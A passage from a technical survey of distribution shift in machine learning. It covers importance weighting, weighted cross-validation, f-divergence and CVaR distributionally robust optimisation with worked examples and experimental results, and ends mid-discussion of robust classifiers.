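The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated, but C must be invertible, and the estimate is poor if C is nearly singular. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C. In the example, the two flagging rates are 75 points apart, so an error of one point in the target's flagging rate changes the estimated prevalence by 1.3 points. If the classifier instead flagged 30 per cent of pneumonia patients and 25 per cent of the others, the same error would change the estimate by 20 points. Estimated weights can also be negative. If the classifier in the example flagged only 4 per cent of target patients, which is below its false-positive rate, the estimated prevalence would be −1.3 per cent. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights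 to zero.

The linear system has a solution whether or not label shift holds. If the target hospital's new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, the extra flags raise the estimated rate of pneumonia. To check the assumption, Lipton and colleagues suggest applying the estimated class weights to the source inputs and testing whether the weighted inputs match the target inputs. They also propose testing for a shift before correcting for it, since a correction can make the classifier worse when there is none.

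### Weights estimated on learned features

For shifts that involve more than class frequencies, one way to avoid the dimension problem is to estimate the ratio on features from a neural network. The ratio is unchanged if the map from inputs to features is invertible. Otherwise, the weight at a given feature value is the average of the true weights over all source inputs with those features. This averaging is harmless when the information missing from the features is irrelevant to the loss, but a network trained mostly on daytime photographs may have discarded information that matters for night-time ones.

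*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, by Fang, Lu and colleagues, describes this as a circular dependency, since good weights require good features and good features require a network trained with good weights. Their method, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between the two. For each small batch of training data, it

1. passes the batch and a few labelled target examples through the current network,
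2. uses kernel mean matching to choose weights that align the two sets, on either their hidden features or their losses, and
3. updates the network with those weights held fixed.

In the loss-based version, the weights only have to make the weighted average training loss match the average target loss for the current network. Many sets of weights do this, so the method no longer aims to recover the true ratio.

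They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40 per cent of the training labels wrong and 1,000 correctly labelled images as the target sample. Kernel mean matching on the raw data gave 44.3 per cent accuracy. Fixed weights computed from the hidden features of a network trained beforehand gave 65.6 per cent, and fixed weights computed from its losses gave 76.4 per cent. Re-estimating the weights during training raised these to about 79 and 80 per cent. The gains were much smaller when only class frequencies changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with some classes 200 times rarer than others in training, unweighted training reached 79.1 per cent, re-estimating the weights during training 81.4 and using the true weights 80.2, with standard deviations of one to two points. Most of the evidence for the method therefore comes from removing wrong labels,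 and these experiments did not test covariate shift.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, reduced the computation the method needs. For each batch, they take a small number of gradient steps, typically one, from the previous weights instead of solving a quadratic program. The new procedure also accepts other estimators, so they can be compared directly. The table shows accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with half the classes 100 times rarer than the rest, and on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) with 40 per cent of labels wrong.

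| Weight estimator | Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) | Seconds per pass through the data | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dynamic method | 74.2 | 17.9 | too slow to finish |
| Kernel mean matching | 74.2 | 5.8 | 64.7 |
| KLIEP | 74.3 | 5.8 | 65.9 |
| Least squares | 74.1 | 5.7 | 64.2 |
| Wasserstein distance | 73.1 | 7.8 | 63.3 |

Unweighted training on ImageNet reached 57.7 per cent, so using any of the estimators mattered more than the choice between them. The estimators differed more in some other tests, such as CIFAR-100, where least squares was less robust to wrong labels. As in 2020, the experiments covered only label noise and class frequencies.

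### The bias from wrong weights

The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the target loss only if the weights are exact. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) notes that no unbiased estimator of the weights is known, so the most one can hope for is that the error vanishes as the data grow. For fixed estimated weights ŵ, the bias follows directly from the definitions:

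$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\hat w\,\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(\hat w-w)\,\ell\big]$$

Errors in the weights matter more where the loss is large, but multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant does not change which model minimises the weighted loss. If the estimated weights ŵ and true weights w both average 1 over the source distribution, and the loss lies between 0 and L, the bias in the expected weighted loss is at most (L/2)·E_source|ŵ − w|. The bias is also at most the root mean squared weight error times the root mean squared loss, which supports fitting the weights by least squares, since this minimises the first factor. If the bias is at most b for every model in the class, the model with the lowest expected weighted loss has a target loss at most 2b above the best in the class. More source data will not reduce this bound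 unless they also improve the weights.

In the two-point example, suppose the modeller estimates weights of 0.5 and 3 instead of 0.25 and 4. The estimated target loss of the ERM line, with slope 1.5, is then 0.70, while the true figure is 0.85. Training with the wrong weights gives a slope of 1.86 and a target loss of 0.21, compared with 0.19 for exact weights. At least in this case, the errors affect the choice of model much less than the estimate of its loss, because the estimated weights still downweight and upweight the correct points.

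Some methods deliberately accept bias. *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) describes relative weights, p_t/(αp_t + (1 − α)p_s), which can be estimated directly and never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the limit is 10, and ordinary weights of 0.25 and 4 become 0.27 and 3.1.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation trains on part of the source data and measures the loss on the rest, so comparing models for the target also takes weights. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by its importance weight. In the leave-one-out version, the score is

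$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell\big(\hat\theta_{-i};x_i,y_i\big)$$

where θ̂₋ᵢ is the model trained without example i. With exact weights, this is an unbiased estimate of the expected target loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples.

In the two-point example, ordinary cross-validation with plenty of data would score the ERM line at 0.40 and the importance-weighted line at 0.71, and wrongly select the ERM line. With the correct weights, the scores are 0.85 and 0.19. With the wrong weights of 0.5 and 3, they are 0.70 and 0.36, so the importance-weighted line still scores better, but its estimated error is almost twice the correct value.

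This makes weights useful even to someone who trains without them. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* addresses the objection that weighting is unnecessary if the model is complex enough. It replies that too complex a model has a huge variance, so one has to choose the complexity, and an unweighted score is heavily biased for that purpose. Setting the penalty in Ma and colleagues' unweighted kernel regression is one such choice.

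Weighted cross-validation cannot detect errors in the weights if training used the same weights. If the estimated weights are too low in a region that is common in the target, that region will count too little in both the training loss and the validation score. A labelled sample from the target avoids this problem because it needs no weights, and it can be quite small. If the held-out source data have an effective sample size of 180, about 200 labelled target examples would usually give a comparison of models that is at least as precise.

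## What does robust optimisation guarantee when probabilities are estimated from a sample?

DRO requires choosing which distributions belong in the uncertainty set. In the mildest case, the model will be used on the source distribution itself, and the only uncertainty comes from having a finite sample. For example, if 20 of 100 sampled patients belong to a high-risk group, the true share could easily be 15 or 25 per cent. The uncertainty set can then be chosen statistically, as the distributions that the sample does not rule out.

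### Divergences as penalties on weights

Suppose each case has one of m possible outcomes, for example membership of one of m groups. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of outcome i in a sample of n cases, and qᵢ its probability under a candidate distribution. An f-divergence measures how far the candidate is from the sample:

$$D_f(q\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{i=1}^m \hat p_i\,f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}\right)$$

The function f is convex, with f(1) = 0. The ratio qᵢ/p̂ᵢ is the importance weight that reweights the sample to match the candidate distribution, so an f-divergence is the average penalty on weights that differ from 1. Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, Σ(qᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ, and f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σqᵢ log(qᵢ/p̂ᵢ).

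If two groups have sample shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and candidate shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the chi-squared divergence is 0.0625 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.028. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence because, for small changes in the shares, every smooth f-divergence is close to f″(1)/2 times the chi-squared divergence, and f″(1) is 1 for Kullback-Leibler and 2 for chi-squared.

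The chi-squared divergence is also the variance of the weights, so it determines the effective sample size. Weights with divergence r have a mean square of 1 + r, which reduces n examples to an effective sample size of n/(1 + r). An uncertainty set of radius r contains exactly the reweightings whose effective sample size is at least n/(1 + r).

### The uncertainty set as a confidence region

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, chose the radius so that the set is a confidence region for the true probabilities. (They write φ-divergence for f-divergence, and Ben-Tal and colleagues published a journal version in 2013.) Their set contains every q with

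$$D_f(q\,\|\,\hat p)\;\le\;\frac{f''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha}$$

where the last factor is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. There are m − 1 because the m probabilities must sum to 1. The formula comes from a standard limit theorem. If q is the true distribution, 2n/f″(1) times the divergence approaches that chi-squared distribution as n grows, so the set contains the truth with a probability of about 1 − α. A decision whose expected loss is at most β for every q in the set therefore has a true expected loss of at most β with at least that confidence.

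The theorem requires f to be twice differentiable near 1 with f″(1) > 0. It holds only asymptotically, and Ben-Tal and colleagues describe a correction for small samples. If the probabilities come from a statistical model with fewer than m − 1 parameters, the number of parameters replaces m − 1 and the set becomes smaller at the same confidence level.

With two outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, the chi-squared radius is 3.84/n. The effective sample size at the edge of the set is 96.3 when n = 100 and 9,996 when n = 10,000. In both cases, the set allows only reweightings that reduce the effective sample size by at most about four examples, which is a very small change to a sample of 10,000.

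In *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, Wang, Glynn and Ye (2014) define a closely related set, which contains every distribution that gives the observed data at least a chosen likelihood. The log-likelihood of q is a constant minus n times Σp̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/qᵢ). This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its arguments swapped, so Ben-Tal and colleagues' model includes the set as a special case. With two outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, the set contains the distributions under which the data are at least 15 per cent as likely as under the observed shares.

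Most earlier work on DRO used only the mean and variance of the data. Wang and colleagues object that this discards information. An exponential distribution with mean 50 and a normal distribution with mean and standard deviation 50 would lead to the same decision, although the best decisions for the two can differ considerably. The worst case among distributions with a given mean and variance is also often implausible, such as one that puts all its probability on two points.

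### One constraint in place of infinitely many

The uncertainty set contains infinitely many distributions, and a decision has to satisfy the loss bound for each of them. Duality reduces this to a single constraint. Write ℓᵢ for the loss under outcome i and r for the radius. For a fixed decision, the worst case is the maximum of Σqᵢℓᵢ over non-negative q that sum to 1 and satisfy D_f(q‖p̂) ≤ r. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the divergence constraint and η to the sum, and write tᵢ = qᵢ/p̂ᵢ. The Lagrangian is

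$$\eta+\lambda r+\sum_i \hat p_i\big[t_i(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda f(t_i)\big]$$

Each weight tᵢ now appears in its own term, so the maximum over all of them splits into m one-dimensional problems. Their solutions involve the conjugate of f, defined as f*(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of st − f(t). The worst case is therefore

$$\max_{q}\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\eta}\Big\{\eta+\lambda r+\lambda\sum_i\hat p_i\,f^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}$$

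The two sides are equal because the problem is convex in q and the sample distribution p̂ lies strictly inside the set. Any choice of λ and η gives an upper bound on the worst case. A solver can therefore show that a decision meets the bound β for every distribution in the set by finding one pair (λ, η) for which the expression in braces is at most β.

Take the two groups with shares 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on the larger group and 0.6 on the smaller. Its mean loss is 0.2 and the standard deviation is also 0.2. For the chi-squared divergence, f*(s) = s + s²/4 when s ≥ −2 and −1 otherwise. The best η here is the mean, 0.2. With n = 100, the radius is 0.0384 and the expression becomes

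$$0.2+0.0384\,\lambda+\frac{0.01}{\lambda}$$

Its minimum is 0.239, at λ ≈ 0.51. The slope of f* gives the worst-case weights, which are 0.90 for the larger group and 1.39 for the smaller. These weights change the groups' shares from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.72 and 0.28.

To train the model, one minimises the same expression over its parameters θ as well as λ and η. The problem is jointly convex in all three if the loss is convex in θ, as in linear or logistic regression. For a deep network, the formula still gives the worst case for any fixed θ, but training is not guaranteed to find the best θ.

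### What the choice of divergence changes

Ben-Tal and colleagues identified the kind of optimisation problem each divergence produces when the losses are linear in the decision. Love and Bayraksan's *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs* classifies the same divergences by whether the worst-case distribution can assign zero probability to an outcome that occurred in the sample, and whether it can assign positive probability to one that did not.

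| Divergence | f(t) | Type of program | Can drop an observed outcome | Can add an unobserved outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation distance | $\lvert t-1\rvert$ | linear | yes | yes |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | conic quadratic | yes | no |
| Chi-squared, arguments swapped | $(t-1)^2/t$ | conic quadratic | no | yes |
| Hellinger | $(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | conic quadratic | yes | yes |
| Kullback-Leibler | $t\log t-t+1$ | general convex | yes | no |
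| Kullback-Leibler, arguments swapped | $-\log t+t-1$ | general convex | no | yes |
| J-divergence | $(t-1)\log t$ | general convex | no | no |

Linear and conic quadratic programs have fast standard solvers. Ben-Tal and colleagues proved that interior-point methods can solve the three general convex cases in polynomial time. The conjugate of the J-divergence has no closed form, but the J-divergence is the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler versions, so they could split it into parts whose conjugates have closed forms. The variation distance gives the simplest program, but its f is not differentiable at 1, so the confidence-region formula does not apply.

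The last two columns matter most when data are scarce. Love and Bayraksan modelled a planner who chooses how much generating capacity to build under six scenarios, each observed once. At the 95 per cent radius, the chi-squared worst case gave the most expensive scenario a probability of 64 per cent and three others zero. The Kullback-Leibler worst case gave the most expensive scenario 72 per cent and kept the probabilities of all six above zero. When they removed the single observation of the most expensive scenario and used the swapped Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst case still gave that scenario 63 per cent. Six observations are too few for an asymptotic formula to be reliable, but the example shows how much the worst case can differ from the data.

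The worst case can include an outcome absent from the sample only if the modeller has listed that outcome in advance and knows its loss. This is realistic for a planner with a handful of scenarios. In machine learning, the outcomes are usually the training examples, and there is no list of the missing ones, so the uncertainty set contains only reweightings of the data.

### The newsvendor test

Ben-Tal and colleagues tested their method on a newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. The seller has a budget of 1,000 and stocks 12 items, each with a demand of 4, 8 or 10 units. Item 1 costs 4 per unit and sells for 6. An unsold unit brings in 2, and each unit of unmet demand costs 4 in lost goodwill. The estimated probabilities of the three demand levels are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

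For this item, an order of 8 units makes a profit of 0, 16 or 8, depending on demand, and an order of 10 makes −4, 12 or 20. Both have an expected profit of 8 under the estimated probabilities, so ordinary optimisation ranks them equally. With a 95 per cent chi-squared region for n = 100, which has a radius of 5.99/100 because there are three outcomes, the worst-case expected profit is 6.3 for an order of 8 and 5.6 for an order of 10, so robust optimisation selects the order of 8.

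In the full test, they solved the robust problem for sample sizes of 10, 20 and so on up to 1,000, using the swapped Kullback-Leibler divergence and a multiple of the Hellinger distance. They then drew 10,000 hypothetical "true" probability vectors around the estimates, about 95 per cent of them inside the chi-squared region, and plotted the average and range of the profits. When the aim was to maximise total profit, the robust orders earned less on average at small n and practically the same at large n. They did better on average when the aim was to maximise the profit of the least profitable item, and their profits varied much less and avoided substantial losses. The choice of divergence made little difference in either case.

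The test's design largely explains both results. Expected total profit is linear in the probabilities, and the hypothetical vectors are centred roughly on the estimates. The ordinary solution is the best one for the estimates, so no other solution could do noticeably better on average. When the objective is the profit of the least profitable item, the budget never forces a choice between items, because ordering 10 units of everything would cost only 600. Many order plans then tie for the best worst-item profit under the estimated probabilities, and the ordinary program may return one that leaves some other item vulnerable to changes in those probabilities. This probably accounts for part of the robust method's advantage. The test also does not check the confidence level, which would require drawing many samples from one true distribution and estimating the probabilities from each.

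### Why one degree of freedom is enough

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) ran such a check in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* and also proved that a smaller radius is enough. When f is scaled so that f″(1) = 2, Ben-Tal and colleagues' radius is χ²₍m−1₎/n. The smaller radius is ρ/n, where ρ is the chi-squared quantile with one degree of freedom. At 95 per cent confidence, ρ is 3.84 however many outcomes there are.

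A region with m − 1 degrees of freedom is large enough to contain the whole vector of true probabilities. A bound on the expected loss can use a smaller radius, because it only requires some distribution in the set to have an expected loss at least as high as the true one. The two radii are equal when there are two outcomes. With 11 outcomes, the quantile for ten degrees of freedom is 18.3, and using it makes the margin above the mean loss about 2.2 times as wide as necessary. With continuous data, every example is a different outcome, so there is no fixed m. The set contains only reweightings of the n observed examples and therefore never includes the true distribution, but the bound is still valid for large n.

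The idea comes from empirical likelihood, a method that the statistician Art Owen developed for confidence intervals. To get an interval for a mean, Owen's method reweights the sample in every way that keeps the likelihood high enough and records the range of the resulting means. No estimate of the variance is needed, since the spread of the data determines how far reweighting can move the mean. Duchi and colleagues extended this from means to the lowest expected loss that any θ can achieve, and from the likelihood to any smooth f-divergence. Their interval runs from

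$$l_n=\min_\theta\min_{D_f(Q\|\hat P_n)\le\rho/n}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]\qquad\text{to}\qquad u_n=\min_\theta\max_{D_f(Q\|\hat P_n)\le\rho/n}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]$$

where P̂ₙ puts probability 1/n on each example. The upper end is the ordinary DRO objective. As n grows, the probability that the interval contains the lowest achievable loss under the source tends to exactly 1 − α, whereas Ben-Tal and colleagues had shown only that it is at least about that.

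Exact coverage requires the examples to be independent draws from the source and the parameters θ to lie in a closed and bounded set. The loss must have finite variance, and there must be a limit on how fast it changes with θ. The function f must be three times differentiable near 1. The two-sided interval also requires that only one θ achieves the lowest expected loss. If the examples are instead successive states of a Markov chain, where each draw depends on the one before, the coverage also depends on the correlations between draws.

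If only an upper bound is needed, the 95 per cent value of ρ falls to 2.71, again for a unique minimiser. Duchi and colleagues also derived the limit for several minimisers, which implies that the upper bound can then fail more often than stated. When several models have the same expected loss, training tends to pick whichever happened to do best on the sample. Neural networks always have several minimisers, since swapping two hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged. These copies do no harm because their losses are identical on every example, but the problem does arise when models with the same expected loss make different predictions.

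Duchi and colleagues simulated the coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals, with 1,250 repetitions at each sample size. The table compares their robust interval with the usual normal approximation, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. The portfolio problem has 20 assets and the newsvendor problem has 20 items. The tail problem is to estimate the average of the largest values of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding t falls only like 1/t³.

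| Sample size | Portfolio: robust | Portfolio: normal | Newsvendor: robust | Newsvendor: normal | Heavy tail: robust | Heavy tail: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 30.1 | 91.4 | 29.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 93.8 | 77.7 | 85.6 | 46.3 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 53.1 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 66.9 | 94.7 |
| 100,000 | – | – | – | – | 94.2 | 94.3 |

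At the largest sample sizes, coverage is close to what the theorem predicts. At small ones, the robust interval contains the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time, and the normal approximation is usually closer to that target. In the heavy-tailed problem, the robust interval needs about 100,000 examples to get close. Duchi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to optimism that remains in the robust estimate. A likely cause in the heavy-tailed case is that rare, very large values are missing from most samples, and reweighting cannot add them. The exact coverage is a useful theoretical result, but the 95 per cent figure is unreliable with only a few hundred examples.

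### The robust loss as a variance penalty

For the chi-squared divergence, the dual formula also shows how the worst case depends on the losses. With η at the mean, the expression to minimise is the mean plus λr + Var/(4λ), and the best λ gives

$$\text{worst case}=\text{mean loss}+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}}$$

This is exact as long as no weight would have to be negative. At 95 per cent confidence and n = 100, that means no loss may lie more than about five standard deviations below the mean. Duchi and colleagues proved that with r = ρ/n the same formula holds approximately for every smooth f-divergence:

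$$\max_{D_f(Q\|\hat P_n)\le\rho/n}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta)]+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}(\ell(\theta))}+\varepsilon_n(\theta)$$

Under the conditions above on the sample, the parameters and the loss, the error ε shrinks faster than 1/√n, uniformly over θ. This does not require a unique minimiser. Since √3.84 is 1.96, the robust loss at 95 per cent confidence is approximately the upper end of the standard confidence interval for a mean, 1.96 standard errors above the sample mean. In the two-group example with n = 100, the worst case is 0.239 for chi-squared, 0.241 for Kullback-Leibler and 0.243 for the swapped version. At n = 10,000, all three give 0.204.

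Minimising this quantity favours models whose losses vary little. A model with a loss of 0.21 on both groups has a higher average loss than the 0.20 of the model in the example, but its variance is zero. With 100 examples, robust training selects this alternative, because the original model's worst-case loss is 0.239. With 10,000 examples, that worst case falls to 0.204, and robust training selects the original model. The switch happens at about 1,500 examples. Switching with sample size is sensible if the model will be used on the source, since a difference of 0.01 in the mean is less reliable when estimated from a small sample.

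Adding the variance term directly to the training loss usually gives an objective that is not convex in θ, even when the loss is. The penalised objective can also fall when a model's losses rise. If the multiplier on the standard deviation were above 2, for example, the objective would be lower for a model with a loss of 0.6 on both groups than for the one with losses of 0.1 and 0.6. The DRO objective cannot fall when a loss rises, because its weights cannot be negative. It is also convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Namkoong and Duchi developed this use of DRO as a convex substitute for a variance penalty in companion work that analyses the chi-squared case for finite samples.

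### More data, less protection against shift

The worst case in the two-group example falls from 0.239 to 0.204 because the set shrinks around the observed shares. With 100 examples, the set allows the smaller group a share of up to 27.8 per cent, and with 10,000 examples, up to 20.8 per cent. Love and Bayraksan proved that, for finitely many outcomes, the worst-case distribution converges to the true source distribution if the radius shrinks like 1/n and the divergence is zero only between identical distributions. Under mild further conditions, the robust solutions approach those of the ordinary problem. Duchi and colleagues proved a similar result for general distributions. In the limit, robust training therefore optimises the same objective as ERM.

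This convergence is desirable when the source is also the target, but it makes the method unsuitable for a lasting shift, which does not shrink as the source sample grows. Suppose the smaller group makes up 25 per cent of the target, giving the model a target loss of 0.225. The uncertainty set includes this target only if n is at most about 245. If the smaller group makes up half of the target, the loss is 0.35, far above the bound at either sample size. With 10,000 examples, robust training would also fail to select the alternative model, even though its loss on that target would be only 0.21.

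The 95 per cent confidence level applies only to repeated samples from the source and does not measure how likely a hospital's patients are to change next year. Raising the level adds little protection against such a change. At n = 10,000, even a 99.9 per cent level would cover a share of at most 21.3 per cent for the smaller group.

Birrell and Shen (2026) make the same distinction for Wasserstein distances in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, where sets that shrink with n protect against overfitting and sets of fixed size suit adversarial training, in which someone deliberately alters the inputs. To protect against a lasting shift, the modeller has to choose a radius that reflects how much the target might differ from the source, and keep it fixed as the sample grows.

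## What does robust optimisation guarantee against a shift of fixed size?

If the radius stays fixed as the data grow, the uncertainty set converges to a ball around the source distribution rather than to the source itself. Every target distribution in that ball has an expected loss no higher than the worst-case loss over the ball, which training minimises. This is joint DRO, in which the weights may depend on both the input and the label, so P(Y|X) can shift as well as P(X).

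In the two-group example, a model has a loss of 0.1 on 80 per cent of cases and 0.6 on the other 20 per cent, so the mean and standard deviation of its loss are both 0.2. Its mean loss on any target within a chi-squared radius of 0.25 is at most 0.2 + √0.25 × 0.2 = 0.30. It reaches this worst case when the groups have weights of 0.75 and 2, which doubles the smaller group's share to 0.4. However large the sample is, robust training with this fixed radius selects the alternative model, which has a loss of 0.21 on both groups. The bound can fail for targets outside the radius. If the smaller group makes up half of all cases, for example, the chi-squared divergence is 0.56 and the first model's mean loss is 0.35.

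### The worst case as an average over the tail

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. In the example, the worst 40 per cent consist of the whole smaller group and an equal number of cases from the larger one, so the CVaR is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. CVaR is also a form of DRO whose uncertainty set contains every reweighting with no weight above 1/α. A group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population has weights of at most 1/α, so its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. The modeller can use this bound without group labels if a lower bound on the group's size is known.

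The dual follows in one line. For any number η and any weights w between 0 and 1/α that average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[w\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[w(\ell-\eta)]\;\le\;\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]$$

where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. The smallest value of the right-hand side over η equals the CVaR. The best η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. At α = 0.4 it is 0.1, which gives 0.1 + 2.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35.

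Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a family of divergences with f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)) for k > 1. A radius of ρ limits the mean of w^k to 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. Hölder's inequality then plays the part that the cap on the weights played above, and the dual is

$$\max_{D_{f_k}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}$$

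Losses below η contribute nothing, and the power k_* gives extra weight to losses far above it. At k = 2 the divergence is half the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared radius of 0.25 means ρ = 0.125. As k tends to infinity, k_* falls to 1 and the formula takes the form of CVaR. A smaller k penalises very large weights less, so it allows more extreme shifts.

This kind of robustness changes little if the model is correct. For linear regression with the right model and symmetric, single-peaked noise, Duchi and Namkoong show that the true parameter minimises the worst-case loss for every f-divergence. The benefit comes when the model is misspecified, as with importance weighting. For example, if groups with different means must share one estimate, minimising CVaR moves that estimate from the overall mean towards the point that minimises the largest distance to any group's mean, and the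 estimate reaches that point as α goes to zero.

### What the guarantee costs in data

A finite sample gives only an estimate of the worst case. For losses between 0 and M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the robust model's worst-case loss approaches the best achievable one at the rate n^(−1/max(k_*, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor. This rate is n^(−1/2) for chi-squared. At k = 1.5 it is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. The constants are also large. With a chi-squared radius of 0.25, their 95 per cent confidence bound on the estimation error for a single fixed model falls below M only after about half a million examples.

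No method can beat the slow rates for every source distribution, because rare events affect the worst-case loss more than the average loss. Suppose the loss is zero except for an event with probability 1 in 10,000. A chi-squared radius of 0.25 lets the shift raise this probability to about 51 in 10,000. With k = 1.5 and the same ρ, the shift can raise it to about 106 in 10,000. But 37 per cent of samples of size 10,000 contain no such event, and the estimated worst-case loss is then zero. Duchi and Namkoong use examples like this to prove lower bounds that match how their rates depend on n, but not how they depend on the number of parameters. For a fixed, well-behaved source distribution, the error of the estimated parameters still shrinks like n^(−1/2).

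Their experiments suggest that the protection can extend to shifts that nobody specified. They replaced between 0 and 10 per cent of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typewritten ones and fitted a linear classifier to features from a small neural network. With 10 per cent typewritten, the error on typewritten test digits was 2.1 per cent under ERM and 0.6 per cent under chi-squared DRO. With 0.17 per cent typewritten, the errors were 11.1 and 9.5 per cent on all typewritten digits, and 19.0 and 10.8 per cent on the typewritten 9, a hard case. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 points. When training included no typewritten digits, the error on them was 17.4 per cent under ERM and 16.8 per cent under DRO. A gain this small is expected, because DRO only reweights the training data.

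On a task with 120 dog breeds, robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3 to 17 per cent, counting a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the top five. It also raised average accuracy from 28 to 38 per cent, which robustness theory does not predict. Duchi and Namkoong attribute the average gain to a regularising effect, so this experiment is weak evidence about shift.

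### Models that drive their users away

A model's errors can themselves change the population. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider a service that retrains on the data of whoever still uses it. If group k has λ_k users in expectation and the current model gives it an average loss of R_k, then in the next round it has

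$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

users, where ν is the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers. A group with higher losses shrinks, counts for less in the next round of ERM and may then have still higher losses.

Groups that start out equal may not stay equal. Suppose two groups of equal size have the true values −1 and 1, the model estimates a single number with squared loss, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay each round. ERM gives 0, so both groups have the same loss. But a small excess of one group moves the estimate towards that group, and the excess grows by about 10 per cent a round. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for such instability, which compares how much reducing one group's loss raises the others' with how sensitive retention is to loss.

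Hashimoto and colleagues propose chi-squared DRO at each round, with a radius of (1/α − 1)², where α is a lower bound on the smallest group's share. The worst-case loss then bounds every group's loss. This radius is larger than necessary for groups below half the population. A group with share α has weights of at most 1/α, so their mean square is also at most 1/α, and a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough. At α = 0.2, that is 4 instead of 16. If the bounded losses are low enough, no group's share falls below α in the next round, so the bound holds there too. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

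In a simulation, two groups each gained 1,000 newcomers a round and lost users in proportion to the classification error. One linear classifier classified both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was no better than chance on the other. The minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs under ERM, but stayed at about 80 per cent under DRO.

They also tested text autocomplete with people. They trained ten simple language models, five by ERM and five by DRO, on 366,361 tweets in which the share of African-American English ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. A thousand crowdworkers each retyped ten tweets, in either African-American or Standard American English, using one of the models. They then rated the model from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system. When these answers were fed into the retention model, the minority's median satisfaction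 was 4.0 under DRO and 3.7 under ERM, and its retention rate was 0.85 under DRO and 0.70 under ERM, with a slight fall for the majority. The rounds were simulated from the survey answers, so no users actually left or came back. The minority also ended up more satisfied than the majority, apparently because users valued completed slang more than completed common words, so the training loss did not quite match what users cared about.

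That mismatch could be worse in other settings, such as lending. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that a loan applicant may stay because the lender approves the loan, whether or not the decision is accurate. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions.

### Why the objection from classification error matters

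Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) ask in their title, *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, and for joint DRO they mostly answer no. People usually judge a classifier by its 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With error rate e, this loss has mean e and variance e(1 − e), so the chi-squared worst case with radius r is

$$e+\sqrt{r\,e(1-e)}$$

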